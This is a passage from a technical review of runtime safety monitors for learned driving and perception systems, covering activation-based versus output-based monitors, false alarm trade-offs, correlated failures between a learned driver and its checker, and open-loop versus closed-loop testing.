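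Their first model, LaneSegNet, maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the lanes it drew were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. A Gaussian mixture over the best internal features reached an AUROC of 0.729, and a classifier trained on failures reached 0.780 with internal features. The same kind of classifier reached 0.825 using only the drawn lanes, described by 167 numbers such as their length, curvature, confidence and consistency of width. Badly drawn lanes often look wrong, so a monitor can use the output itself to detect failures.

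Combining the two sources gave 0.811, which was 0.014 lower than the output-only monitor. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.008, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also combined the finished risk scores instead of the features. When this monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.78%, compared with 32.86% without the internal features.

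The other model was VAD, an end-to-end planner from 2023, tested on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. Its internal planning features are a list of 512 numbers. The monitor without internal access read 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC for five definitions of failure.

| Failure | Internal features | Vehicle state, command and path | Both |
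|---|---|---|---|
| Path over 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |
| Touches the road boundary when the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the internal features never brought a statistically clear improvement. The first three rows favour the monitor that receives the path, because the researchers used the path to help define those failures. They therefore included the last two rows, which cover paths that come too close to a pedestrian or cross the edge of the road. These failures also depend on where the pedestrian and the edge are, which the 24 numbers do not include. Even so, internal features did no better on clearance, which neither monitor predicted well,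 and did worse on the boundary.

A weak baseline could also easily have led to the opposite conclusion. For a failure defined as a path error above 2 metres or a new collision, internal features scored 0.844, better than vehicle state and command (0.753) or path and command (0.815). Only the monitor that combined state, path and command scored higher, at 0.900.

Some of the high scores are misleading. The navigation command alone predicted errors in the final direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Suppose, for example, that 20% of frames are turns, with a 40% failure rate, and that 2% of the other frames fail. A monitor that flags every turn and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.85, even though it cannot tell which turns will fail. Within sharp turns, all the monitors in the audit were close to chance at predicting direction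 errors. For lateral errors, the best AUROC on strongly curved paths was about 0.70.

The audit does not rule out useful information in the activations. VAD computes its path from them, so an ideal monitor given both would never do worse than one given only the path. Scores probably fell slightly because the 512 extra numbers gave a small classifier more accidental patterns to learn. A larger monitor or more training data might change the result. Advani and colleagues studied only two models, and the VAD tests were open-loop, so the planned path never affected what happened next. Their measure for LaneSegNet also leaves out lanes that the model missed entirely or invented.

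### The case for looking inside

Activations should help a monitor most when a detector misses an object. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian, its output contains no suspicious box to flag, but its early layers may still respond to the person's shape. Schotschneider and colleagues report that Yatbaz and colleagues monitored two lidar-based detectors for missed objects and found that earlier layers revealed errors better than the final layer. If a monitor reads activations, this result supports reading them from early layers. The study did not compare activations with a strong output monitor, so it does not contradict the audit. *LFA* (2026) continues this line of research on camera-based detectors, and *TRIM* (2026) does so by following activation statistics over time.

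Direct evidence from closed-loop driving came in October 2026. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, monitored three end-to-end models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, on simulated routes and tried to predict collisions and rule violations up to two seconds ahead. Each model keeps separate internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map. The monitor gives every element a risk score ℓ and combines N of them as

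ρ = τ log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ / τ))

where τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1, three elements at 0 and one at 4 give about 2.7. Their plain average is 1, which would hide most of the warning from the one dangerous element.

The best output-based monitor checked recent plans and controls for sudden changes. The table compares its AUROC with that of the internal monitor. The middle column gives the result for a classifier trained on the same output features.

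| Driving model | Changes in plans and controls | Same features with a trained classifier | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715 | 0.791 | 0.833 |
| UniAD | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.868 |
| VAD | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.853 |

The internal monitor had the highest score for all three models and added less than 3% to the computing time. But part of its advantage came from extra training to distinguish collisions with moving objects, collisions with fixed objects and rule violations. Without that extra training, its AUROC on DriveTransformer fell to 0.793, almost the same as the 0.791 from output features.

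The results were also less consistent when the researchers fixed the alarm threshold before the test, as a carmaker would have to. On DriveTransformer, the internal monitor warned before 44% of failures and the output-based one before 60%, with a slightly lower rate of false alarms. On UniAD and VAD, the internal monitor warned before more failures than any other monitor. The decisive step in the audit was adding internal features to a strong output-based monitor, which Liang and colleagues did not do.

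A test combining the two designs could settle the matter. Researchers would need closed-loop failures from several models, and a baseline that reads the vehicle's state, the command, the path and any detected objects. They would then add activations from early and late layers, keeping the labels and training method the same. They would also need to report missed pedestrians separately and compare turns only with other turns. If activations still did not help detect missed pedestrians, there would be little reason to demand them from suppliers for this purpose.

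Some monitors can work with partial access to a driving system's internals. *EvoEye* (2026) predicts collisions from signals inside several driving modules, so the system must expose those signals but not necessarily every neuron.

Internal access can also help engineers understand why a model fails. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features and found that in near-collisions the model attended to the critical vehicle too late. When they replaced its wrong predictions with correct ones, its plans improved. An alarm based only on outputs could have warned of the same near-collisions, but it would not have given engineers this explanation.

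### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags only 1% of good scenes. If one scene in 10,000 is a failure, the chance that an alarm is right is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

or less than 1%. In a million scenes, the monitor raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one good scene in 10,500.

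AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so a high score can hide this problem. In their main comparison, Liang and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flag up to 5% of safe frames. That could produce three minutes of false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving.

Engineers can trade missed failures against false alarms by moving the threshold. In simulated lane-keeping, the best model that Sharifi and colleagues tested caught 63% of safety violations using its middle forecast, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Using a near-worst-case forecast, it caught 98.5% of violations, but about 60% of its alarms were correct. That share would be lower on roads where violations are rarer than in the simulations.

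Dario and colleagues use three measures that make the trade-off visible. Each is a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected its output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted its output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network was right and the monitor rejected its output.

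Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. In the example above, the safety gain is 0.000095, the residual hazard 0.000005 and the availability cost about 0.01. The monitor removes nearly all the hazard, but it rejects about a hundred good outputs for every bad one it catches.

### Evidence from aircraft and drones

Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The design-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The out-of-distribution monitor compared four image properties, such as brightness, with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor drew boxes around activations just before the output. The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

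| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Design-domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The activation boxes were the most selective, rejecting 11% of images and catching 20% of the errors, about twice as many as random rejection would catch. The researchers did not compare them with a monitor based on outputs alone, such as the network's confidence scores.

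The ranking changed when the researchers damaged the images. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images. The activation boxes caught 6% of those errors, while the monitor of image properties rejected every image, including those the network got right. Under medium frosted blur, the two monitors together caught 29% of errors. The three types therefore cover different problems, but Dario and colleagues conclude that they reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

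A drone study shows how false alarms can reduce safety. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, used a network that labels roads, buildings, trees and people in an aerial image and proposes places to land. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The simplest monitor ran the same network again on a high-resolution view of each proposed spot. Other versions added either Monte Carlo dropout or a rule that rejects a spot when the network's output does not clearly favor safe or unsafe labels, or both. The researchers measured the hazard of the chosen spot on a scale from 0 to 1.

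| Monitor | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected | Reduction in hazard | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution view | 82% | 11% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| With cautious rule | 90% | 19% | 0.122 | 2.5 s |
| With dropout | 82% | 11% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| With both | 91% | 21% | 0.132 | 36.4 s |

The cautious rule rejected more unsafe spots but made the outcome worse on average, because it also rejected good spots and left the drone with poorer ones. When the researchers shifted pixels to imitate a camera fault, hazard fell by only 0.053 with the rule, compared with 0.134 without it. The rule helped only when they changed the brightness. Dropout took about half a minute longer and barely improved safety, possibly because this network has only two dropout layers. With only 70 test images, the small differences in the table may be due to chance. Still, the most useful monitor examined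 the relevant area more closely without reading any activations.

### False alarms on the road

Driving data show a similar trade-off. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, predicted a detector's errors from weather, road type, time of day and image quality. A decision tree and a simple statistical classifier gained no more safety than a monitor that raised alarms at random. The researchers' own monitor, which uses readable rules, rejected good outputs on only 1.4% of images, but its safety gain was just 1.75%. The figures for different monitors are not strictly comparable, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor but do not.

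Salvi and colleagues also looked at just the errors that could cause a crash with a stopped car ahead, which occurred on about 0.5% of images. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these errors but rejected good outputs on 77% of all images. The monitor with readable rules caught none. It was mainly useful for describing the conditions under which the detector is reliable, and engineers can use that description to write the operational design domain.

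Comparing a model's stated reasoning with its path also produces many false alarms. In *Drive the Thoughts*, such monitors wrongly flagged between 18 and 44 of 91 safe plans. They cannot detect an unsafe plan that matches the reasoning.

A false alarm does less harm if the car slows a little instead of stopping. Engineers can also limit when the monitor acts. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a hazard analysis to find the situations in which a perception error is dangerous, since the same error may be harmless at another speed or distance. Suppose only 2% of scenes have anything close enough to matter, and all the dangerous failures occur in them. If the monitor from the earlier example acts only in those scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 199 false ones over a million scenes in total, so almost a third of its alarms are correct.

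To apply such a limit, the car has to detect that something is close. If it relies on its own object list for this, failing to detect a pedestrian can also switch off the monitor that should have caught the failure. A lidar signal or another separate source avoids this, as long as it does not miss the same pedestrian.

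## Whether the checker fails in the same situations as the learned driver

A checker prevents a collision only if it works in the situations where the learned driver fails, and its average accuracy is a poor indicator of whether it does.

Suppose the driver and the checker each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that calls for a safe response. The car has an accident when both fail on the same demand:

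P(both fail) = P(driver fails) × P(checker fails | driver fails)

If the driver and the checker each fail on one in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If the checker misses 10% of the driver's failures, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often, even though the checker's overall failure rate is the same. A checker that failed on 1% of all demands, independently of the driver, would fail ten times as often overall. But it would fail together with the driver only once in 100,000 demands, a tenth as often as the checker that misses 10% of the driver's failures.

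### Why separately built systems fail together

Some situations are hard for almost any system. If one system fails on a random demand, that demand is probably harder than most, so a second system is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the resulting formula:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

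Here p_A and p_B are the average failure rates of systems A and B. The difficulty θ is the chance that a system fails on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both systems.

In an invented case, 1% of demands involve a person in dark clothes on a wet night. The learned driver and the checker each fail on 10% of these demands and on no others, so each fails once in 1,000 demands on average. Even if their failures are independent within these demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 of all demands, or one in 10,000. The product p_A × p_B accounts for 1% of that figure, and the covariance accounts for the rest. If the checker instead failed only on shiny tankers in daylight, the two would never fail together and the covariance would be slightly negative.

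Experiments with conventional software found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) summarise two of these experiments, one on missile-detection programs and one on thousands of entries to a programming competition. Adding a second, separately written program reduced failures by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. For programs that fail once in 1,000 demands, independence would have meant a factor of 1,000. Mobileye's estimate that its three-part design fails at a rate on the order of ε² assumes the independence that these experiments did not find. None of the programs was a neural network, however, so the exact factors may not apply to learned driving.

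### A safer controller in a less safe vehicle

Training changes which situations the driver fails in, so it can also change how useful an unchanged checker is. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their controller was a single end-to-end network that learned by trial and error, and they saved five versions at successive stages of training. Their safety monitor used no machine learning. It tracked objects across pairs of lidar measurements, estimated their relative speed and triggered emergency braking when an object came within the braking distance.

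Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor, and each trip ended when the vehicle crashed or reached its destination. The trips covered every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers then replayed the same driving commands with the monitor switched on. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and counted any earlier alarm as false. The monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented. The table gives the results for the lightest traffic, with 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map.

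| Controller version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Version 5 was the safest controller without the monitor, but the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes for version 5 than for any other version. With the monitor on, version 5 crashed slightly more often than version 2. The same happened at all four traffic levels, and the gap was widest with twice as many vehicles. At that level, version 5 had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 when the monitor was off and 18% more when it was on.

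Version 5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over the four levels. An engineer who reused the monitor's coverage measured on version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

These cars were far worse than any real one. Even version 5 with its monitor crashed about once every eight kilometres in light traffic. Terrosi and colleagues used one sequence of training and reported no confidence intervals, so the small gap in light traffic could be chance, and the study does not show how often the effect would occur in a mature product. They present it as proof that the effect can happen. The replay method could capture crashes that the monitor prevented but not crashes that it caused, for instance by braking hard in front of another car.

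Suppose a fleet drives the same distance before and after a training update, and in both periods the checker prevents 95% of crashes with stopped cars and 20% of crashes with pedestrians who step out between parked cars.

| Driver's failures | Before: total | Before: prevented | Before: crashes | After: total | After: prevented | After: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 80 | 76 | 4 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
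| Pedestrian between parked cars | 20 | 4 | 16 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The driver now fails half as often, yet crashes rise from 20 to 25. The increase comes entirely from the ten additional pedestrian failures. If pedestrian failures had stayed at 20, coverage would still have fallen from 80% to 57.5%, but crashes would have fallen too, to 17. A drop in coverage is therefore not dangerous by itself, but the vehicle becomes less safe when the driver starts to fail more often in a way that the checker handles badly.

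### New errors after retraining

Retraining can add such failures while it improves average accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to tell normal computer-network sessions from attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the original had classified correctly. These "regression faults" were less than 0.5% of the test sessions but nearly half of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors.

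The data had nothing to do with driving, but any network can change in this way when training adjusts its weights. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how it could affect a car that measures distance with both a camera network and lidar. If the camera network works in situations where the lidar is weak, and retraining removes that ability, the two can start to fail in the same situations even though the camera network has improved on average. They had not tested this case, but they did find regression faults in groups of networks that decide jointly.

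A checker can also become outdated when the vehicle changes but the software is not updated. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (November 2026), Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues simulated a simple vehicle that steers around ten obstacles to a goal. Its checker keeps the distance to each obstacle longer than the braking distance. When the researchers weakened the brakes or made the vehicle heavier without updating the checker, collisions occurred. Once they updated the checker with the new values, there were no collisions.

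If braking drops from 5 to 4 m/s² for the car in the earlier examples, its braking distance at 50 km/h grows from 19 to 24 metres, so a checker still using the old value would act about five metres too late. Counting interventions would not be a reliable way to detect such problems. In the simulation, a lighter vehicle or a stronger engine led to more interventions, although the vehicle did its task as well as before or better.

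### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for one type of system. Their example was the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, and its secondary channel is much simpler and hard-wired. Either channel can shut down the reactor.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A fails on a share p_A of demands. B may be so simple that it contains no fault that could ever cause a critical failure, and q_B is the probability that it does contain one. If B is perfect in this sense, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about whether B contains a fault, because that is a property of B's whole design. So

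P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q_B

This multiplication is valid even though some demands are harder than others. What remains is the risk of a cause common to both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement. With C as the probability of such a cause, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × q_B

Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for q_B. With these values, the system fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands. Half of that bound comes from C, so even a flawless B could at most halve it.

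Their example of a common cause is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel-control computers and used the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit also monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. A mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer had therefore disabled the independent check.

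The theory requires engineers to state the critical safety property exactly and produce strong evidence, such as a formal proof, that B always satisfies it. If B fails once in testing, the developers can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace the channel. A second channel can also stop the system unnecessarily, so its false alarms add to those of the first.

In a car, a rule for following distance might meet these conditions, but a neural network that supplies the distance would not. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a possibly perfect one seems unlikely for any real application. If B is certain to be imperfect, q_B equals 1 and the bound is p_A, as if the car had no checker. Zhao, Littlewood and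 colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the condition to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that fails so rarely that it is practically perfect, but a learned pedestrian detector would have difficulty meeting that condition too.

A checker with learned perception, such as Waymo's AI-based validation layer, can still prevent most accidents. But its developers cannot use this theory to show that it does, so they have to measure how often the checker and the learned driver fail together.

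### What makes two systems fail differently

Developers can give the learned driver and the checker different sensors, training data, network designs or methods. Each difference prevents some of the failures the two would otherwise share, but not all of them.

| Difference | Failure it can separate | Failure that can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Low sun blinds the camera but not the radar | A glass barrier is hard for both camera and lidar to detect |
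| Training data | One dataset has few wheelchair users | Neither dataset has people in costumes |
| Network design | One network loses small, distant objects | Both learn the same wrong label from the data |
| Learned model and written rules | The model misreads an unfamiliar shape that still reflects lidar | The object is outside both sensors' view |

The physical case for using different sensors is strong, but they can still fail together. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites a joint hazard analysis by Zendel and colleagues, which found that reflective and transparent objects cause problems for both cameras and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats independent sensor failures as a reasonable assumption for isolated conditions such as sunlight in a camera. The assumption is less reasonable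 when software delays or freezes the data before the car combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. This conclusion comes from a classification of faults, not from measured failure rates.

Bloomfield and colleagues tested a converted golf cart whose lidar was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot and stop the vehicle. In the laboratory, the lidar missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, a problem that had not appeared in simulation. Because the cramped laboratory affected the sensors, the test is better evidence of a wrong assumption about coverage than of how lidar performs on a road.

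To measure how often two detectors fail on the same objects, researchers have to compare them object by object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for camera and lidar and relates their disagreements to the attributes of each object. For a safety argument, the most important count is how many labelled objects both detectors miss, because these misses produce no disagreement that could reveal them.

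There is less evidence on training data and network design. Researchers who combined character-recognition networks in the 1990s found that choosing the training carefully could make the networks' errors more diverse, but they gave little practical advice on how to do it. In a test with a radio-controlled car, Bloomfield and colleagues used one network to decide whether the car was on a straight or a corner, and a specialised network to steer on each. The combination steered much better than a single network in offline tests. But the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist, so the whole system depended on it.

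An advantage of written rules is that they do not change when developers retrain the driver. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor differed from the controller in two ways: it used written rules, and it had a sensor that the controller did not use. It prevented between 54% and 76% of crashes, depending on the controller and the traffic. That is a large benefit, but at least 24% of the crashes still happened, and the share varied with the controller's training even though the monitor itself was not trained.

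### Can the AI keep learning on the road?

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) are more optimistic about architecture. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, an ESREL conference paper, they argue that developers can often avoid having to prove that the AI itself is safe. They consider research on safe AI worthwhile but warn against focusing on it too much, because such proofs are likely to require simpler or more constrained AI, which removes part of the reason for using it. They also argue that with the right design around it, the AI can keep learning during operation without becoming safety-critical.

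Two designs add AI to a machine that already has conventional control software. In the first, a separate safety function, like the trip system of a reactor, can bring the machine to a safe state. A new monitor observes the machine and selects in every cycle whether the AI or the conventional software controls it. If the AI performs badly, the conventional software takes over before the safety function has to act. A poor AI then causes interruptions rather than accidents, provided that the developers show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.

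The second design has no separate safety function and works like Simplex, with the old software as the backup for the AI. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first design but consider the second viable where the machine changes state slowly enough for the monitor to hand over control in time.

Because both designs treat the AI as a black box, they write, "it doesn't really matter whether the AI continues to improve or not". That holds if the safety function can handle every situation the AI might create. If it handles only some, as Terrosi and colleagues' monitor did, its coverage depends on which situations the AI creates, and those can change as the AI keeps learning.

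The choice between these cases depends on the machine. A reactor has a small set of measurable limits and a shutdown that is safe from almost any state. But a pedestrian can step in front of a car within its stopping distance, and the safety function has to detect the person before it can respond. Winther and Fredriksen suggest lidar or radar with simple rules for avoiding collisions, and a cable under the road for keeping in lane. The cable would limit the function to roads that have one. The lidar proposal resembles the monitor whose coverage fell to 57%, although a better-engineered monitor would presumably do better. They acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, citing autonomous driving as an example.

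Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, support the distinction between safe AI and safe use of AI. But they concede that the checker may itself need AI, because perception is difficult without it. They want AI-based checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. A checker could be more reliable overall and still miss many of the learned driver's failures, so developers would have to demonstrate its reliability in the situations where the driver fails.

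### Testing the pair after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the driver and checker together whenever the learned part changes. This takes a lot of testing. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 3/p demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. To show that the joint failure rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 failure-free demands after every update.

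Measuring the checker separately saves effort only if developers reuse failures from an older version of the learned driver, and the new version may fail in different situations. If the checker catches 30 of 30 driver failures, developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of such failures. But a driver that fails once in 1,000 demands needs about 30,000 demands to produce 30 new failures.

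Simulation makes the work more manageable because developers can run the new driver on a fixed set of scenarios with the checker off and then on, as Terrosi and colleagues did, and count the crashes that remain for each type of situation. They can add more of the difficult scenarios to collect failures faster, if they then weight the results by how often each situation occurs on the road. They should also list every scenario that the old pair of driver and checker handled and the new pair does not, because an improved average can hide these cases. Developers need to repeat the tests when the checker's software changes, or when new brakes, tyres or loads alter the distances its rules depend on.

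## Whether tests before release predict behaviour on the road

Developers who rerun simulated scenarios after each update assume that the results predict how the vehicle will behave on the road. They assume the same of every score they calculate while training a network. The evidence supports this assumption for some measures and contradicts it for others.

### What a score leaves out

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that penalises wrong outputs. For a network that labels objects, the usual loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. A network can have a lower average loss than another and still miss more pedestrians. Suppose one network assigns p = 0.99 to 999 pedestrians and p = 0.01 to one other, whom it fails to recognise. Its average loss is 0.0146. A second network assigns p = 0.985 to all 1,000 and recognises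 everyone, but its average loss is higher, at 0.0151.

Developers can change what the loss penalises. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a detector that the supplier DENSO built for self-parking cars. Its training loss penalises bounding boxes that leave part of a pedestrian uncovered. On simulated images, the detector made about as many accurate predictions as one trained with a standard loss, but fewer unsafe ones.

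Developers also measure accuracy on held-out data, which they keep out of training, to check whether a network has merely memorised its examples. But held-out data usually come from the same collection as the training data and share its gaps. The DENSO detector usually failed to recognise animals because its training data contained none, and a held-out set from that collection would have contained none either. Breaking results down by lighting, distance or weather reveals more than an average does, but only for conditions that someone thought to list.

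Even a complete set of such results describes each prediction separately, but a crash follows from a sequence of them. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls mean squared error a poor guide to driving because engineers cannot trace how small errors lead to a failure.

### How half a degree becomes a lane departure

Suppose a network steers a car along a straight road at 50 km/h and always turns the front wheels half a degree too far to the right. In an open-loop test, every frame comes from a recording of a person driving in the middle of the lane. The network's steering doesn't affect the next frame, which still shows the middle of the lane, so its average error is half a degree.

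In a closed-loop test, the error moves the car. With a steering error δ in radians, a speed v and a distance L between the axles, the car drifts sideways in t seconds by about

y = v² δ t² / (2L)

For L = 2.7 metres, the drift is 0.31 metres after one second and 1.25 metres after two. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in under two seconds unless the network corrects its course.

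Suppose the network steers back by k degrees for every metre that the car is off centre, and keeps the car's heading steady. The car settles where this correction cancels the 0.5-degree error, which is 0.5/k metres from the centre. With k = 1, it stays half a metre off centre, within its lane. With k = 0.25, it would settle two metres off centre, so it leaves the lane. The open-loop test gives both networks the same score because the recording contains no off-centre images.

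### Two studies of steering networks

In 2021, researchers measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. They used three open-source networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which turn camera images into a steering angle. All three came from a public competition and were trained on about 34,000 images of real driving. The researchers first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on simulated images was within 2.5 degrees of the error on matching real images in more than 95% of comparisons, compared with 66% for Chauffeur.

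They then ran each network through 90 scenarios in a simulator called PreScan, varying the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. A network failed the open-loop test if its average steering error reached 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane. The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In all but two borderline cases of disagreement, the network passed the open-loop test and failed the closed-loop one. The researchers also looked for conditions in which the open-loop test, which takes fewer resources, would be enough, but no rule they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

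Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, replicated an earlier version of this study and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that averaging the error over a whole run hides a short burst of large errors. For example, if the steering is off by half a degree for 57 seconds and by eight degrees for the last three, the average is 0.9 degrees and the network passes. They therefore measured the error only over the three seconds before the car left the track. They took the correct steering angle from the most similar image in a person's drive on the same part of the track.

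The researchers trained two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track, both in reality and in a simulator. The training data included near-failures so that the networks could learn to recover. They added fog, blur and other disturbances to the camera images to cause failures. Each network had 18 failing and 18 normal cases per setting.

| Setting | Agreement, Autumn | Agreement, Chauffeur |
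|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 94% | 100% |
| Physical car | 83% | 86% |

When Stocco and colleagues averaged the error over whole simulated runs, as the original study had, the open-loop test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. How the error was averaged therefore explains much of the original disagreement. But they could select the last three seconds only because a closed-loop run had already shown where the car left the track. Their result shows that large steering errors precede a failure, which helps engineers explain it, but not that developers could have predicted the failure from recordings alone.

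Most of the remaining disagreements were false alarms. In one, the human driver had corrected the car's course after a bend, while the network steered straight ahead and also stayed on the track. An open-loop test counts such a difference as an error even when both ways of driving are safe. According to the 2021 study, software that only warns the driver does not need a closed-loop test, because its errors do not change the next image.

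### From steering to planning

The networks in both studies only kept a car in its lane. Wang, Jiang and colleagues at the supplier Bosch asked the same question about newer end-to-end planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). They collected published results for models that other researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop.

The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each mistake, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. One set of open-loop results was the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's. The other came from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a planned four-second path against recorded traffic and combines five measures:

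score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5E) / 12

The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the models matched their ranking by driving score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. N stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on drivable ground, T for time to collision, C for comfort and E for progress.

| Open-loop measure | Models | Rank correlation with driving score |
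|---|---|---|
| Path error | 7 | −0.36 |
| Combined NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| Drivable ground alone | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision alone | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions alone | 8 | 0.45 |

A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, since smaller errors should accompany higher driving scores. The correlation of −0.36 for path error is compatible with chance. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven models, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Other researchers had already shown how little path error can reveal. Their simple network, which received only the car's own speed and acceleration, matched the best models on recorded drives.

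The much higher correlation of 0.90 is still weak evidence about safety. Wang, Jiang and colleagues got the same correlation by multiplying only the scores for drivable ground and progress, without any measure of collisions. The closed-loop score also rewards finishing the route. A model called SafeDrive avoided collisions best in the open-loop test but came fifth of eight in the driving score, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. They suggest that the effect of a small hesitation could grow if, for instance, the car misses a green light, falls behind and runs out of time. The exact ranking is uncertain because only eight models were tested and the driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

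Harder recordings may make open-loop tests more informative. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on more varied traffic, and the model with the largest path error also drove worst in the closed-loop test. But UniAD drove best, even though VAD had the smallest path error.

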